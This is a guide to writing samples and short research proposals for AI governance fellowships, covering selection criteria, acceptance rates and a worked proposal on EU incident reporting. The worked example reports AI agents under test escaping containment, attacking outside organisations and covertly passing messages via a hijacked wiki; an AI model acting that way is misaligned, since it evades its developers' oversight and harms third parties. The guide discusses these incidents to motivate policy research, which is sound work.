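# Writing samples and research proposals for AI governance fellowship applications

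## What the programmes ask for and how they select

An AI governance fellowship is a funded programme, usually lasting two to three months, in which participants carry out a project on AI policy under a mentor. AI governance covers the laws, policies, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use AI, and the study of them. Students use the fellowships to enter the field, as do civil servants, engineers, lawyers and academics who want to change careers. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of the alumni of GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale University in 2016, hold a lasting job in the field one year after finishing. Selectors know most applicants only through their applications, so the outcome depends heavily on writing: answers to set questions, sometimes a short project idea, and later a written task.

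Four programmes give a fair picture of the range. GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* lists a salary of £12,000 for the London research fellowship. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on AI and national security, offers a three-month fellowship in Washington, London or remotely. It pays $18,000, or $24,000 to senior fellows, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (ERA) lasts ten weeks, pays £10,000 and takes both technical and governance researchers, according to ERA's *About the Fellowship*. Pivotal ran its nine-week London programme from June to August 2026.

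| Programme and round | First submission | Later stages | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, research track, winter 2027 | "Written application" | 20-minute automated reasoning test; paid work test; interview and references | No figure for this track |
| IAPS, spring 2027 | Initial application | Written task and short recorded interview; live interview | Up to 45 |
| ERA, winter 2027 | Short essay questions, about two hours | Interview for the top 20% or so; shorter second interview and references | About 30 to 35, over three streams |
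| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | Main form, under an hour for most; 15 to 30 minutes more per mentor | Short video interview; work task from the mentor; personal interview | About 25 |

### The first submission

None of the four programmes mentions a separate writing sample in these descriptions, meaning existing work that shows how an applicant reasons and writes. GovAI mentions only a "written application", with no research proposal either. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, from a round earlier, called the first stage "a written submission". The forms may well ask for more. *GovAI Winter Fellowship 2026*, a listing on the site Equal Opportunities, included a CV, essay answers on experience, career goals and research interests, and a proposed project idea among the required material. The listing is second-hand and concerns an earlier round, and the site's owners tell readers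 to check the details for themselves, so it is a good reason to have a project idea ready but not a reliable guide to GovAI's current wording. GovAI has since taken applications for summer 2027, with a deadline of 22 November 2026.

IAPS gives hardly more detail about its first stage. Applicants can state a preference between a research track and an applied track (hands-on policy work such as running workshops or helping to assess grants), and can say whether they would rather pursue their own project. ERA says its form consists of personal and essay questions. Pivotal's form is different because part of it goes to a particular mentor, so an applicant who names three mentors writes three extra sections.

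Reuben (2026), in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, announced ERA's round on 31 August with a deadline of 13 September, and encouraged early applications because ERA reviews forms as they arrive and makes offers as soon as it finds suitable people. But ERA scheduled its first interviews for late September, after the deadline, so applying a few days early probably gives only a modest advantage.

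### How many get in

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, and hosted 81 fellows (74 according to the director's note in the same report). That suggests an acceptance rate of a little under 0.5%, but the estimate is rough because the total combines London and Washington, and some 2025 applicants were applying for places in 2026. The number of places rose by 125% over the year, faster than applications, so the increase in applications did not obviously make GovAI harder to get into.

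IAPS is about as selective. Its *2025 Year in Review* reports 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. Pivotal puts its own acceptance rate at around 3% and that of similar programmes at 1 to 5%, a range that looks too high for the two think tanks. ERA has not given a rate for winter 2027. Demand has grown at the Institute for Law and AI too, where applications to the research fellowship were 9.5 times higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

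These rates are a poor guide to any one person's chances, since they depend on who else applies, and successful applicants vary widely. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, ten of them senior fellows. They include a former Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of the US Army, a Marine Corps pilot, several doctoral students and a second-year undergraduate in mathematics and political science. One had just finished a GovAI fellowship. Applicants with no track record therefore compete with people who have long ones, though some are evidently still selected.

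### What selectors say they look for

GovAI publishes four criteria. *Quality of work* is the ability to produce research that is clearly written, insightful and even-handed, and GovAI is particularly excited about strong reasoning and concise writing. *Relevant expertise* means any skills or knowledge likely to help with AI governance, with no strict degree requirement. *Judgement* is the ability to prioritise between research directions and good intuitions about which are feasible. *Team fit* covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty and rigour, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career in the field. Candidates need not have all these strengths already, as GovAI also looks for "positive signs of being able to develop" them.

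The criteria have been stable from round to round, and GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* repeats them almost word for word. The Washington version counts policy advice as well as research, and it stresses good-faith engagement across party lines. An essay for that fellowship that dismisses one party's position without describing it fairly would presumably fail on even-handedness.

ERA says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it values "reasoning transparency and epistemic humility above all else". Reasoning transparency means writing so that a reader can see which evidence supports each claim and how confident the author is. Epistemic humility is, roughly, being honest about the limits of what one knows. ERA wants to see how candidates think through a problem as well as what they conclude, and it likes people who can reason from first principles while still drawing on the literature.

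IAPS looks primarily for "demonstrated good judgement", along with an aptitude for understanding the implications of AI. Fluency in the topics it works on is also a key part of selection. Research and writing skills are "a strong plus" but not necessary, since some fellows will do no research. The emphasis was different in 2024, when IAPS had only ten places and one kind of fellow. Its advertisement then asked for people who could write clearly in a professional style, tie recommendations to specific stakeholders, and explain why they believe what they believe, with sources and a sense of how far to trust them. Good writing is still likely to matter for applicants to the research track.

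Pivotal leaves much of the decision to individual mentors, so their criteria are the ones worth studying. In a call for biosecurity fellows, Pivotal said that its website has a section on what each mentor wants in a mentee, and that a great match with one mentor can often matter more than overall background.

GovAI's comfort with uncertainty, ERA's reasoning transparency and IAPS's 2024 wording about confidence in sources all describe much the same habit. But a list of criteria does not show how much each one counts, and an organisation can sincerely value humility while markers who are tired from reading many applications reward fluency.

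### When the project takes shape

A research proposal briefly states a question, why it matters, how the author would answer it and what they would produce. How much it counts in an application depends on whether anyone intends to carry it out, and for most of these programmes the real project comes later.

GovAI fellows choose their own topic. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with input from a supervisor. ERA develops project ideas with its fellows after making final offers. It asks new fellows about their background, goals and initial research directions, and a research manager then picks the mentor. IAPS usually embeds fellows in a supervisor's existing workstream, and those on its research track scope a question with that supervisor in the first weeks. The mentor makes the final decision on whether to accept a fellow.

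So a project idea in an application to GovAI or ERA will probably change, and the selectors know this. They can still learn from it whether the applicant can find an important question that one person could answer in about three months, which is very close to GovAI's definition of judgement. None of the programmes explicitly says it reads ideas this way, but it is hard to see what else selectors could learn from an idea when the fellow will choose again in week two. Applicants therefore have more reason to worry about justifying their topic poorly than about choosing the wrong one.

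The idea itself counts for more in two cases. IAPS accepts a limited number of independent proposals in each cohort, from fellows who have an especially strong idea, the skills to work on it alone and a supervisor to support it. IAPS may fund the proposed plan, so its feasibility matters. The other case is Pivotal, which used to select fellows first and find them mentors afterwards. In *Applications Open*, Häberli and Tilman (2025) announced a "mentor-first" model in which applicants apply to one or more named researchers. Pivotal now expects projects to be well scoped from the start, although applicants can still ask to be matched with a mentor. Under this model, even a good proposal would be unsuitable if it ignored the mentor's own research.

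### Inside one hiring round

*Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) is ERA's unusually frank account of how it chose its 2023 fellows. ERA then stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and the fellowship also covered climate change, nuclear weapons and biosecurity. ERA received 631 applications from 556 people in 22 days. AI governance received the most applications, 167. More than half of all applications arrived within three days of the deadline.

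Applicants sent a CV, on which ERA put "minimal weight", and answered open-ended questions about their motivation, reasoning and previous experience, plus some on their subject. ERA invited 80 of them (13%) to an interview of about thirty minutes. The research manager for the subject asked each candidate the same questions, partly to test knowledge and partly to see how people reasoned about something they had not prepared. ERA then ranked candidates within each subject by a weighted average of application and interview, in the ratio 5:3. It had planned for about 20 fellows but took 31 (5% of applications and 39% of interviewees), some of them remotely, because it thought the field was so strong. OscarD does not say how many of the 31 worked on AI governance, so the rate for those 167 may not be 5%.

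Interviews changed the order of candidates considerably. Application and interview scores showed only some positive correlation, which ERA took as a reason to keep interviewing. The two scores may still agree well across all applicants, because ERA interviewed only the people with the best written applications, and a correlation is weaker when the scores being compared fall in a narrow range. Writing still made up five-eighths of the final score.

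ERA staff marked all the answers on one application together, which ERA concluded was a mistake. Evaluators scored differently, and a marker who had liked an applicant's earlier answers might be inclined to like the next one too. Luck presumably played some part in the results of applicants near the cut-off. OscarD proposed having one person mark all the answers to a given question, which would mean waiting until after the deadline. ERA's hiring software did not allow this in 2023, and ERA still reviews applications as they come in, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal.

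Word limits also caused problems because the form let applicants exceed them, and staff found deciding on penalties "difficult, time-consuming and noisy". Adding a few extra sentences therefore doesn't seem worth risking a penalty of unknown size. ERA also judged several applicants to be over-qualified and thought it should have been clearer about whom the programme was for, so not every rejection was based on the writing.

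Personal contacts were among the most common ways applicants heard of the fellowship. Each referral source's share of fellows was fairly close to its share of applications, so personal contacts do not seem to have helped much in selection.

ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form, but the 17 fellows who replied to its later survey reported an average of 6.8 hours, with a standard deviation of 5.8 and a range from one hour to twenty. A few very long efforts probably pull the average up. Nine of the 17 thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right. OscarD called the two-hour request unrealistic and a mistake by ERA. Many successful applicants went well over the guideline, but we can't tell whether the extra hours got them in, because ERA surveyed only people it had accepted, and those it rejected may have spent just as long.

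In its 2024 round, IAPS also set a two-hour limit, but it assessed applications primarily on short essays answering questions on the form, which markers read without the author's name. It asked applicants to leave out cover letters, photographs and irrelevant personal details, and its hiring staff declined requests for meetings. IAPS was trying to keep identity out of the first judgement altogether, whereas ERA had only given the CV little weight. Anonymity does not solve the problem that ERA found, since a marker who reads one person's answers in a row can still be swayed by the first. But it meant that a famous university or employer could help an applicant only to the extent that it showed in the answers. IAPS's description of the spring 2027 round does not mention anonymous marking.

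## Writing samples and answers to application questions

Applicants for AI governance fellowships may not have to submit a writing sample. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) mentions no sample for its summer 2027 fellowship in US law. Its application is a form that takes about 20 minutes, followed by two interviews. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, may ask for samples after its general application, depending on the track and the mentor. Several think tanks that work on AI ask for a sample when they hire staff, as do some policy fellowships in related fields. Their rules are a reasonable guide to what other selectors would accept.

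RAND, a large American policy research organisation, calls the writing sample "very important" in judging candidates for research posts. But there is little evidence that writing samples identify better researchers. MATS tried a writing-sample test on some of its policy applicants, but MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* has data on only 82 people, too few for strong conclusions, and does not settle whether the test is worth keeping.

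### Choosing and presenting a sample

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University prefers writing samples that are single-author policy research, according to its job advertisement *Research Fellow Applications*. It also accepts any other piece of at least two pages, including a class paper. CSET's *Research Analysts*, which had a July 2026 deadline, sets the same minimum but states no preference for policy work. For one communications post, CSET required the applicant to be the only author.

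Selectors presumably prefer single-authored samples because they can't tell whose reasoning a joint paper shows. An applicant whose best work is joint can send a section they drafted alone and say who did what, for example "I ran the interviews and wrote sections 2 and 4; my co-author did the statistics".

Applicants choosing a writing sample should usually put quality before relevance to AI. RAND's *AI Policy Resident* (2026) allows a journal article, a thesis, coursework or a paper from an earlier job, if it shows analytical and communication skills. Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), from the organisation that became LawAI, invited optional samples that "need not relate to our focus areas". A careful paper on water regulation will therefore probably do better than a hurried one on AI. If two pieces are equally good, CSET's preference is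 a reason to send the one on policy. An applicant whose sample is unrelated to AI has to show knowledge of AI elsewhere, most likely in the application answers.

Length limits vary. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) allows at most 2,500 words for its science policy fellowship. The American Security Project, a think tank whose interns work on AI among other subjects, accepts at most two pages, which is CSET's minimum. New America, a Washington think tank, accepted up to three pieces totaling 40 pages for its 2025 class of fellows. A self-contained piece of exactly two pages would satisfy all four, and one of about 2,000 words would satisfy all but the American Security Project.

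If a paper is too long to submit whole, the best excerpt is usually a section with one complete argument, in which the applicant raises a question, weighs some evidence and reaches an answer. Introductions and literature reviews make poor excerpts because they consist mostly of other people's views. The applicant should keep the excerpt's references, mark any gaps in the text and define terms introduced in the missing pages.

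It also needs a short note. New America's *Class of 2025 National Fellows Program Application Instructions* required a cover page with each piece's title, publication, date and a description of one to three sentences. That is worth copying even where nobody asks for it. An invented note for a thesis excerpt could read:

> This writing sample is Section 4 of my master's thesis on medical device regulation (June 2026, 60 pages). In the thesis, I examine why two regulators reached opposite decisions on the same device, and in this section I test whether they had seen different evidence. I wrote it alone, and my supervisor commented on one draft.

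People who work in government or companies often can't share what they have written. RAND let applicants for its *AI Policy Research Associate* position who had no shareable writing send a summary of one or more recent projects, in less than a page. If a programme has no such rule, it is worth asking whether it would accept a summary.

### Producing a sample in a week or two

Brundage (2024), drawing partly on experience at OpenAI, calls written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy", and tells newcomers that many useful pieces need no big new insight, such as a book review, a conference summary, or a comment on a recent paper or news story. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy and strategy research* similarly suggests writing analyses of existing AI policy work, posting them on a blog and asking for feedback.

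For an applicant with only a fortnight, a response to a single policy document is probably the best choice, because the question is already set. The document could be a bill, a company's safety policy or a think tank report, as long as it recommends something specific. The response should address one question about it, such as whether a proposed reporting rule would have covered a particular recent incident. Reading the document and its main sources probably takes roughly three or four days alongside other work, and drafting two pages takes two or three more. That leaves about a week for comments and a rewrite. The most useful comments may come from someone who supports the proposal the piece criticises, since they will notice unfairness first. A conference summary is quicker to write but gives the applicant less room to show judgement.

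### Reasoning transparency, step by step

Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, is the fullest account of how to practise the reasoning transparency that ERA asks for. Muehlhauser starts from the question that readers of any analysis want answered: "How should I update my view in response to this?"

The first step is to lead with the conclusion. Muehlhauser recommends opening with a summary of the main findings, each linked to the section that supports it. In a two-page sample, a summary of one or two sentences is enough.

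Next, the author should say which evidence matters most to the conclusion. Long reports often present ten considerations as if they all counted equally. Muehlhauser admits he did something like this in a report on carbohydrates and obesity, where he did not make clear that his conclusions relied on randomised trials more than on any other evidence. In his later report on treatments for insomnia, he said outright that his conclusions came almost entirely from such trials.

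Major claims need a confidence level. Words like "plausible" and "likely" are often enough, but readers interpret them differently, so a probability can be worth the effort for a claim that the whole piece depends on. Muehlhauser gave a 70% confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, because that forecast was the point of the report, and added that the estimate was unstable. When he mentioned in passing that good sleep matters to health and performance, he wrote only that this "seems likely".

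Finally, the author should say what they did not check. Muehlhauser lists about eighteen kinds of support a claim can have, from careful study of research the author is qualified to assess, to skimming, to a vague impression. The author can tell the reader which kind applies in a few words. Muehlhauser introduced one claim about a sleep-measuring device with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he says would rarely appear in a scientific paper. It also helps to describe the process, as he did when he disclosed that he had spent less than an hour on a rapid review.

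An author can overdo all this. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a 125-endnote review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and he thinks that level of effort isn't worthwhile for most analysts. *Limits to Legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that some reasoning is hard to spell out. Its example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which searches through a readable sequence of board positions but also relies on a less readable neural network. An experienced official's sense that a proposal will fail in committee may be similarly hard to explain. Muehlhauser's guide allows such judgements if the author labels them as intuitions.

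### A paragraph rewritten

Both paragraphs below are inventions for illustration, including the agency and the figures. The vague version comes first, at 100 words:

> Governments are struggling to keep up with AI, and many people now recognise that serious incidents are going unreported, which puts society at significant risk. Experts agree that we urgently need more transparency. Incident reporting works in other industries, such as aviation, and there is no reason it shouldn't work for AI. Policymakers should therefore work with industry, academia and civil society to develop a comprehensive reporting framework that promotes safety while supporting innovation.

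The rewrite is about the same length:

> The national AI agency should require developers to report serious security incidents within 72 hours. My main evidence is twelve publicly reported incidents. In nine of them, the agency first heard from the press, typically about five weeks late. The count excludes incidents that never became public. I think a deadline would probably shorten the delay (about 80% likely), but I am unsure whether it would reduce harm, because the agency has only four people to act on reports. Aviation has similar rules, but I have read only summaries of how well they work. I have not checked what compliance would cost small companies.

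The revision moves the recommendation from the fifth sentence to the first and specifies who should do what, and by when. "Policymakers should work with industry" was too vague for a reader to disagree with. The revision also drops the old opening sentence because it would fit almost any paper on AI and supports no particular proposal.

"Many people now recognise" and "experts agree" implied a consensus without naming anyone who shared it. The twelve incidents replace them because a reader could look those up, and "rests mainly on" makes clear that the argument fails if the count is wrong. The sentence about missing incidents is important because developers may have told the agency promptly and privately about incidents that never reached the press, in which case the real delays are shorter than the count suggests.

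The rewrite also separates two claims that the first version combined in the word "works". The author is fairly confident that a deadline would speed up reporting but much less confident that faster reports would prevent harm, and explains the doubt. Aviation, which the first version used as proof, is now only a comparison, and one the author has barely studied. The rewrite ends with the cost to small companies instead of a warning. The author has not checked that cost, and an opponent would probably raise it first.

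The rewrite still gives no reason for choosing 72 hours over a week, and a full sample would need one.

### Answers about motivation and plans

Application forms also ask why applicants want the place and what they will do afterwards. The best available data on how such answers fail come from BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses. In 2024 it reviewed the applications it had rejected in the previous round of its AI governance course and found that four mistakes accounted for 92% of the rejections. In the table below, a "path to impact" means the steps by which an applicant's plan could change a decision or outcome.

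| Mistake | Share of rejections | BlueDot's invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Path to impact too vague | 37% | Wants to learn about AI governance in order to make better career decisions about AI |
| Misunderstood the course's focus | 32% | A bank's lawyer who will handle its compliance with the EU AI Act |
| Path to impact too complex | 17% | Plans an environmental policy degree, investment banking and a start-up before founding an AI auditing body |
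| Contradictory goals | 6% | About to start an AI policy job at the European Commission, but also plans to found a company straight after graduating |

BlueDot's invented strong answers are more specific but not especially grand. In one, an actuary who wants to move into AI governance research has talked to friends in the field and spent an afternoon building a spreadsheet to estimate how much AI will add to cybersecurity risk. The actuary enjoyed the exercise and names two organisations to apply to after the course. Even an afternoon's work is evidence that the plan is serious. In another, a master's student is undecided between AI policy and climate advocacy, but says which fellowships and jobs they would pursue if they chose AI policy. BlueDot doesn't mind applicants being undecided, but it objects to them stating two incompatible plans as if both were certain.

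These percentages apply only partly to research fellowships. BlueDot's course exists to help people into careers that matter, so a weak career plan counts heavily against an applicant. A fellowship also has to judge whether someone can produce good research in about three months, and it probably rejects many people for weak reasoning, which is not among BlueDot's four mistakes. At programmes as selective as GovAI's and IAPS's, many rejected applicants presumably made no identifiable mistake and lost to stronger candidates. The 32% partly reflects confusion between AI policy and corporate compliance, which may be less common among people applying to a think tank. The figures also cover only rejected applicants, so they do not show how many successful ones were just as vague.

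The advice to be specific seems to carry over. The Legal Priorities Project asked its 2023 applicants which career paths they were considering and how the fellowship would further their goals, which is close to BlueDot's question. Georgetown University's *Creating a Competitive Application*, which covers fellowships in general, says that a candidate who wants to do "cybersecurity work" will stand out less than one who aims for a research post at a named think tank. It adds that an application "is not a contract", so a candidate can name a definite goal without committing to it.

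### Making evidence of skill easy to find

A reviewer may spend only a few minutes on a first reading, so good evidence is of little use if it is hard to find or interpret. BlueDot Impact gives the example of an applicant who reports a grade of "HB" in a module identified only by its code, a paper in a journal identified only by its initials, and doing "well" in a school debating competition. Reviewers try to look such things up but often fail in the time they have. The applicant could instead write something like "Second of 140 students in administrative law", which is short and which anyone can understand.

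BlueDot also finds that applicants leave out things that would help them, including personal blogs, independent projects, online courses, voluntary work and running a student group. But a reviewer given seven projects may look closely at only one or two, and not necessarily the best, so it is safer to describe the strongest project in detail and give the others a line each. A link to a draft is better than an offer to send it, since a busy reviewer is unlikely to ask.

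Applicants should include their most important evidence in an answer as well as in the CV, because selectors may give the CV little weight. ERA's selectors, for example, barely counted it in 2023. If markers read answers without names, as IAPS's did in 2024, applicants should describe the work and check the rules before adding a link that identifies them.

### Uncertainty under a word limit

Application forms leave little room to express uncertainty. The Legal Priorities Project limited each answer to 750 characters, or roughly 120 words. One of its questions covered the applicant's motivation, the challenges of the subject and the skills they would bring, which left about 40 words for each. Applicants also can't put a plain claim in the main text and the exact probability in a footnote, as Muehlhauser sometimes did, because application forms don't have footnotes.

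Being brief and expressing uncertainty conflict less than they seem to, because many hedges take up space without telling the reader anything. "It could potentially be argued that licensing might have some negative effects on smaller firms" uses 15 words and leaves the writer's view unclear. "Licensing would probably hurt smaller firms, though I have seen no cost data" uses 13 words and includes the writer's view, their confidence in it and a gap in the evidence.

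A short answer usually has room to qualify only one claim properly, and it should be the claim that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Applicants can state minor claims without a hedge if they are confident of them, and cut them otherwise. In a career plan, the doubt most worth stating is one the fellowship could settle, such as whether the applicant prefers research to working in government, because it also explains why they are applying.

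## Short research proposals

A research proposal of 200 to 500 words has to cover eight points in a sentence or two each: the question, who would use the answer, what existing work leaves open, the method, the timetable, the output, what could go wrong, and why this applicant should do it. Applicants can usually cut background on why AI matters, since selectors at an AI fellowship already believe it does.

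### The parts of a proposal

A good research question has at least two possible answers that would lead someone to act differently. "Should the UK government publish its test results before a company releases a model?" qualifies because a yes and a no would lead to different policies. "Gaps in AI evaluations" is only a topic, and a fellow could read about it for months without finishing anything.

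The applicant should then name the office that will make the decision and explain how the work would reach it, because officials rarely come across a paper by chance. If the project has no audience yet, the applicant should say so. Such a project can still be good, as with a plan for a crisis that would suddenly make governments willing to act.

A short proposal only needs to name the two or three closest pieces of existing work and what each leaves open. Writing "Little research exists on this" is risky because the selector may have published research on the topic.

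In the method, applicants should say which documents they would read, which cases they would compare and roughly how many people they would interview. Newcomers have an advantage in laborious work, because senior researchers seldom have time for it. One doctoral student spent a day cataloguing AI researchers' tweets about OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model. Colleagues were so interested that the student added some statistics and later made GPT-2 a case study in their thesis.

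Fellows in a programme of 8 to 12 weeks usually spend the first two or three weeks reading and narrowing the question, which leaves six to nine for the rest of the project. AI Safety Camp, which runs team research projects, asks project leads for a first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. The least ambitious version is worth a sentence even in a short proposal, because it shows selectors what the project would produce if the work went slowly.

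The output does not have to be a long paper. GovAI mentions reports, white papers, journal articles, op-eds and blog posts. An official may find a short memo or draft legal text more useful.

Applicants should distinguish between ways a project could fail and ways it could do harm, as AI Safety Camp does. For example, a project could fail because nobody agrees to an interview, whereas a catalogue of weaknesses in companies' safeguards could do harm by helping people get round those safeguards. Many governance projects carry no serious risk of harm, and applicants needn't invent one.

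The sentence about the applicant should show that they can carry out the proposed method. For example, someone who proposes to compare Chinese and European rules should mention their ability to read Chinese before their degree.

### The Heilmeier Catechism and why proposals fail

An older checklist includes many of the same points. George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote its eight questions for assessing research programmes. DARPA still relies on them, according to its *Heilmeier Catechism*.

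| Heilmeier's question, in short | Part of a fellowship proposal |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | The question |
| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | What existing work leaves open |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Method and sources; why this applicant |
| Who cares, and what would change? | The decision-maker and the decision |
| What are the risks? | What could make it fail or do harm |
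| What will it cost? | Usually nothing beyond the stipend; mention paid data or travel |
| How long will it take? | What fits in 8 to 12 weeks |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | A draft by the halfway point; the output |

The "final exam" question is the hardest to apply to governance research. A fellow can't promise that a ministry will adopt a recommendation, and finding out whether it does would take years. A more realistic test is whether two or three people who work on the issue say they could use the result.

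The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* recommend the catechism to applicants for research grants. According to the foundation, one of the most common failings in otherwise well-written proposals is not making clear why the project would matter to society. Vague methods are another problem, because they prevent reviewers from judging the plan's merits. The foundation also tends to reject proposals that bundle loosely connected projects, and advises people with several ideas to submit them separately.

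This guidance concerns grants, where the funder pays for the project described. A gap in the method probably hurts an applicant less at GovAI and ERA, where the real project comes later, than in an independent proposal to IAPS. Failing to explain why the project matters is likely to hurt everywhere. The foundation gives no figures for how often each problem occurs.

### Finding a question

Applicants who don't have a research question yet can start from published lists of ideas. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collects suggestions from GovAI researchers on subjects ranging from nuclear safety in China to who controls the computing power used for AI. The forum post of the same title that introduced the list warned that each idea was only its author's view and that some would take several years. The list is now mainly of historical interest.

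In 2024, Markus Anderljung and Moritz von Knebel edited a larger collection of 78 ideas, one of many included in *List of lists of project ideas in AI Safety*. ILINA, a research programme with a particular interest in the global south, referred applicants for its 2025 junior fellowship to this collection. ILINA described the questions in its own call as starting points for applicants' projects.

Among newer lists, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is probably the most useful for governance applicants. It separates problems where experts disagree from those where they agree on an answer that nobody has put into practice. It also identifies who is best placed to deal with each problem, which gives an applicant a first guess at the decision-maker. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, takes account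 of the growing use of autonomous AI agents but focuses on scientific research.

Lists of research questions go out of date quickly. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, ask whether the US Department of Homeland Security could improve, partly because President Biden's executive order on AI had given it an important role. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Barnard and Robertson also say that neither of them had held a research post in AI governance. An old list can still suggest an area, but the applicant should then look for a recent change in it, such as a new law or an incident. Other applicants will have read the same lists, so a question copied word for word is unlikely to stand out.

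Mentors' own pages are often more current. On a MATS mentor page, McKenna Fitzgerald, who works at RAND, offers fellows a choice between studying one trigger scenario in depth and mapping many. Earlier fellows worked on preparedness for AI-enabled biological attacks and for unemployment caused by AI. An applicant to such a mentor can choose one option and explain why.

### Testing it before writing

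Most people's early research ideas are bad. Some researchers, looking back on their first years, put the share at 80% or more. The figure is a guess, but it is a good reason to try a first idea out on readers before spending weeks on it. A common recommendation is to write down at least ten ideas and ask someone more experienced to rank the best few. People shown a single idea are often politely encouraging, but ranking several forces them to say which are weaker.

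Critics of this "lean startup" approach object that it rewards whatever senior researchers already find interesting. They cite quantum physics, where supervisors steered students away from questions about the theory's foundations for decades, which may have delayed quantum computing. This is a good objection to planning a whole career this way, but a weaker one to planning an application this way, because those same senior researchers often read the applications.

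Once an idea looks promising, the applicant can send an outline of about a page to around ten people who know the subject. The applicant should tell them what kind of comment would help, such as whether someone has already done the work or whether a particular argument holds. Applicants without contacts can write to researchers whose papers they cite, or start with recent fellows, who may be easier to approach. A busy expert may not reply even if the idea is good.

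Some checks take only an evening and can rule out a project before anyone else reads the proposal. The applicant should search for a paper that already answers the question, confirm that the law or policy is still in force, and check that the necessary documents are public. The applicant should also imagine the most striking result the project could produce. If nobody would act differently on learning it, the idea probably isn't worth pursuing.

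Successful applicants have not always done all this in advance. One Pivotal fellow, a lawyer by background, arrived knowing only that they wanted to study the liability of AI companies, mainly under UK law. Three or four possible mentors were unavailable, and the fellow found one shortly before the programme began. The fellow spent the first three of the nine weeks on subquestions and outlines, which they sent to outside experts with a note that reading them would take 15 to 20 minutes. They spent the next three weeks on drafts and the last three on finishing the paper. Most others in the group completed their projects after the fellowship ended. Under Pivotal's newer mentor-first model, an application this open might do worse.

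### A worked example

The applicant and proposal in this example are invented, but the law and incidents are real. The applicant begins with the question "How should AI agents be regulated?" AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The question covers every country, every kind of harm and every policy tool.

Recent events help to narrow the question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The applicant therefore chooses the EU as the jurisdiction and failures during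 testing as the problem. They choose reporting as the policy tool because the public knows about these cases largely through the companies' own disclosures. The question becomes whether the EU should require developers to report containment failures during internal testing, meaning cases where an AI system gets out of the environment its developers meant to confine it to.

The first thing to check is whether the law already requires this. The European Commission treats agents as covered by the existing definitions in the EU's AI Act. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". But according to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious only if it leads to a result such as death, serious harm to health or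 property, or major disruption of critical infrastructure, so an escape that damages nothing may not count.

Article 2(8) of the Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Pistillo (2025), however, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a company puts a system into service when it starts using it internally, and that the separate exemption for scientific research, Article 2(6), covers only systems built and used solely for research. On this reading, the exemptions may not cover the break-in if OpenAI was already using the model for its own work. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended other parts of Article 2 but not these exemptions. The applicant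 should also check the current text of Article 55 for amendments.

Because the law is unclear, the idea is still worth pursuing. The next step is to check whether someone has already answered the question. Küsters has called for the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents from testing, through its code of practice, guidance or a dedicated mechanism. A proposal that only recommended a reporting channel would therefore add nothing. The open question is which failures developers should have to report.

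Another incident shows why that is difficult. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the code of practice sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for misbehaviour that harms nobody. OpenAI did file a report, so the applicant can't claim that companies report nothing.

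Here is the proposal, in about 200 words:

> Should the EU require AI developers to report containment failures during internal testing? In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it exempts testing before release, and lawyers disagree about whether these cases are exempt. The AI Office could settle this in guidance. Pistillo has analysed when the Act covers internal models, and Küsters has called for a reporting channel, but neither defines which failures developers should report. I would draft a definition, apply it to the incidents disclosed in 2026, and count the serious escapes and the trivial faults it catches. I would also interview about eight lawyers and safety staff at AI companies, or work from public documents if too few agree. In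 twelve weeks I would write a four-page memo for the AI Office, with draft wording. Published reports could help attackers, so I would recommend confidential ones. I think a duty to report is probably justified (about 70%), though a broad one might discourage testing. I handled data-breach notifications at a law firm for two years.

### The proposal as a selector might see it

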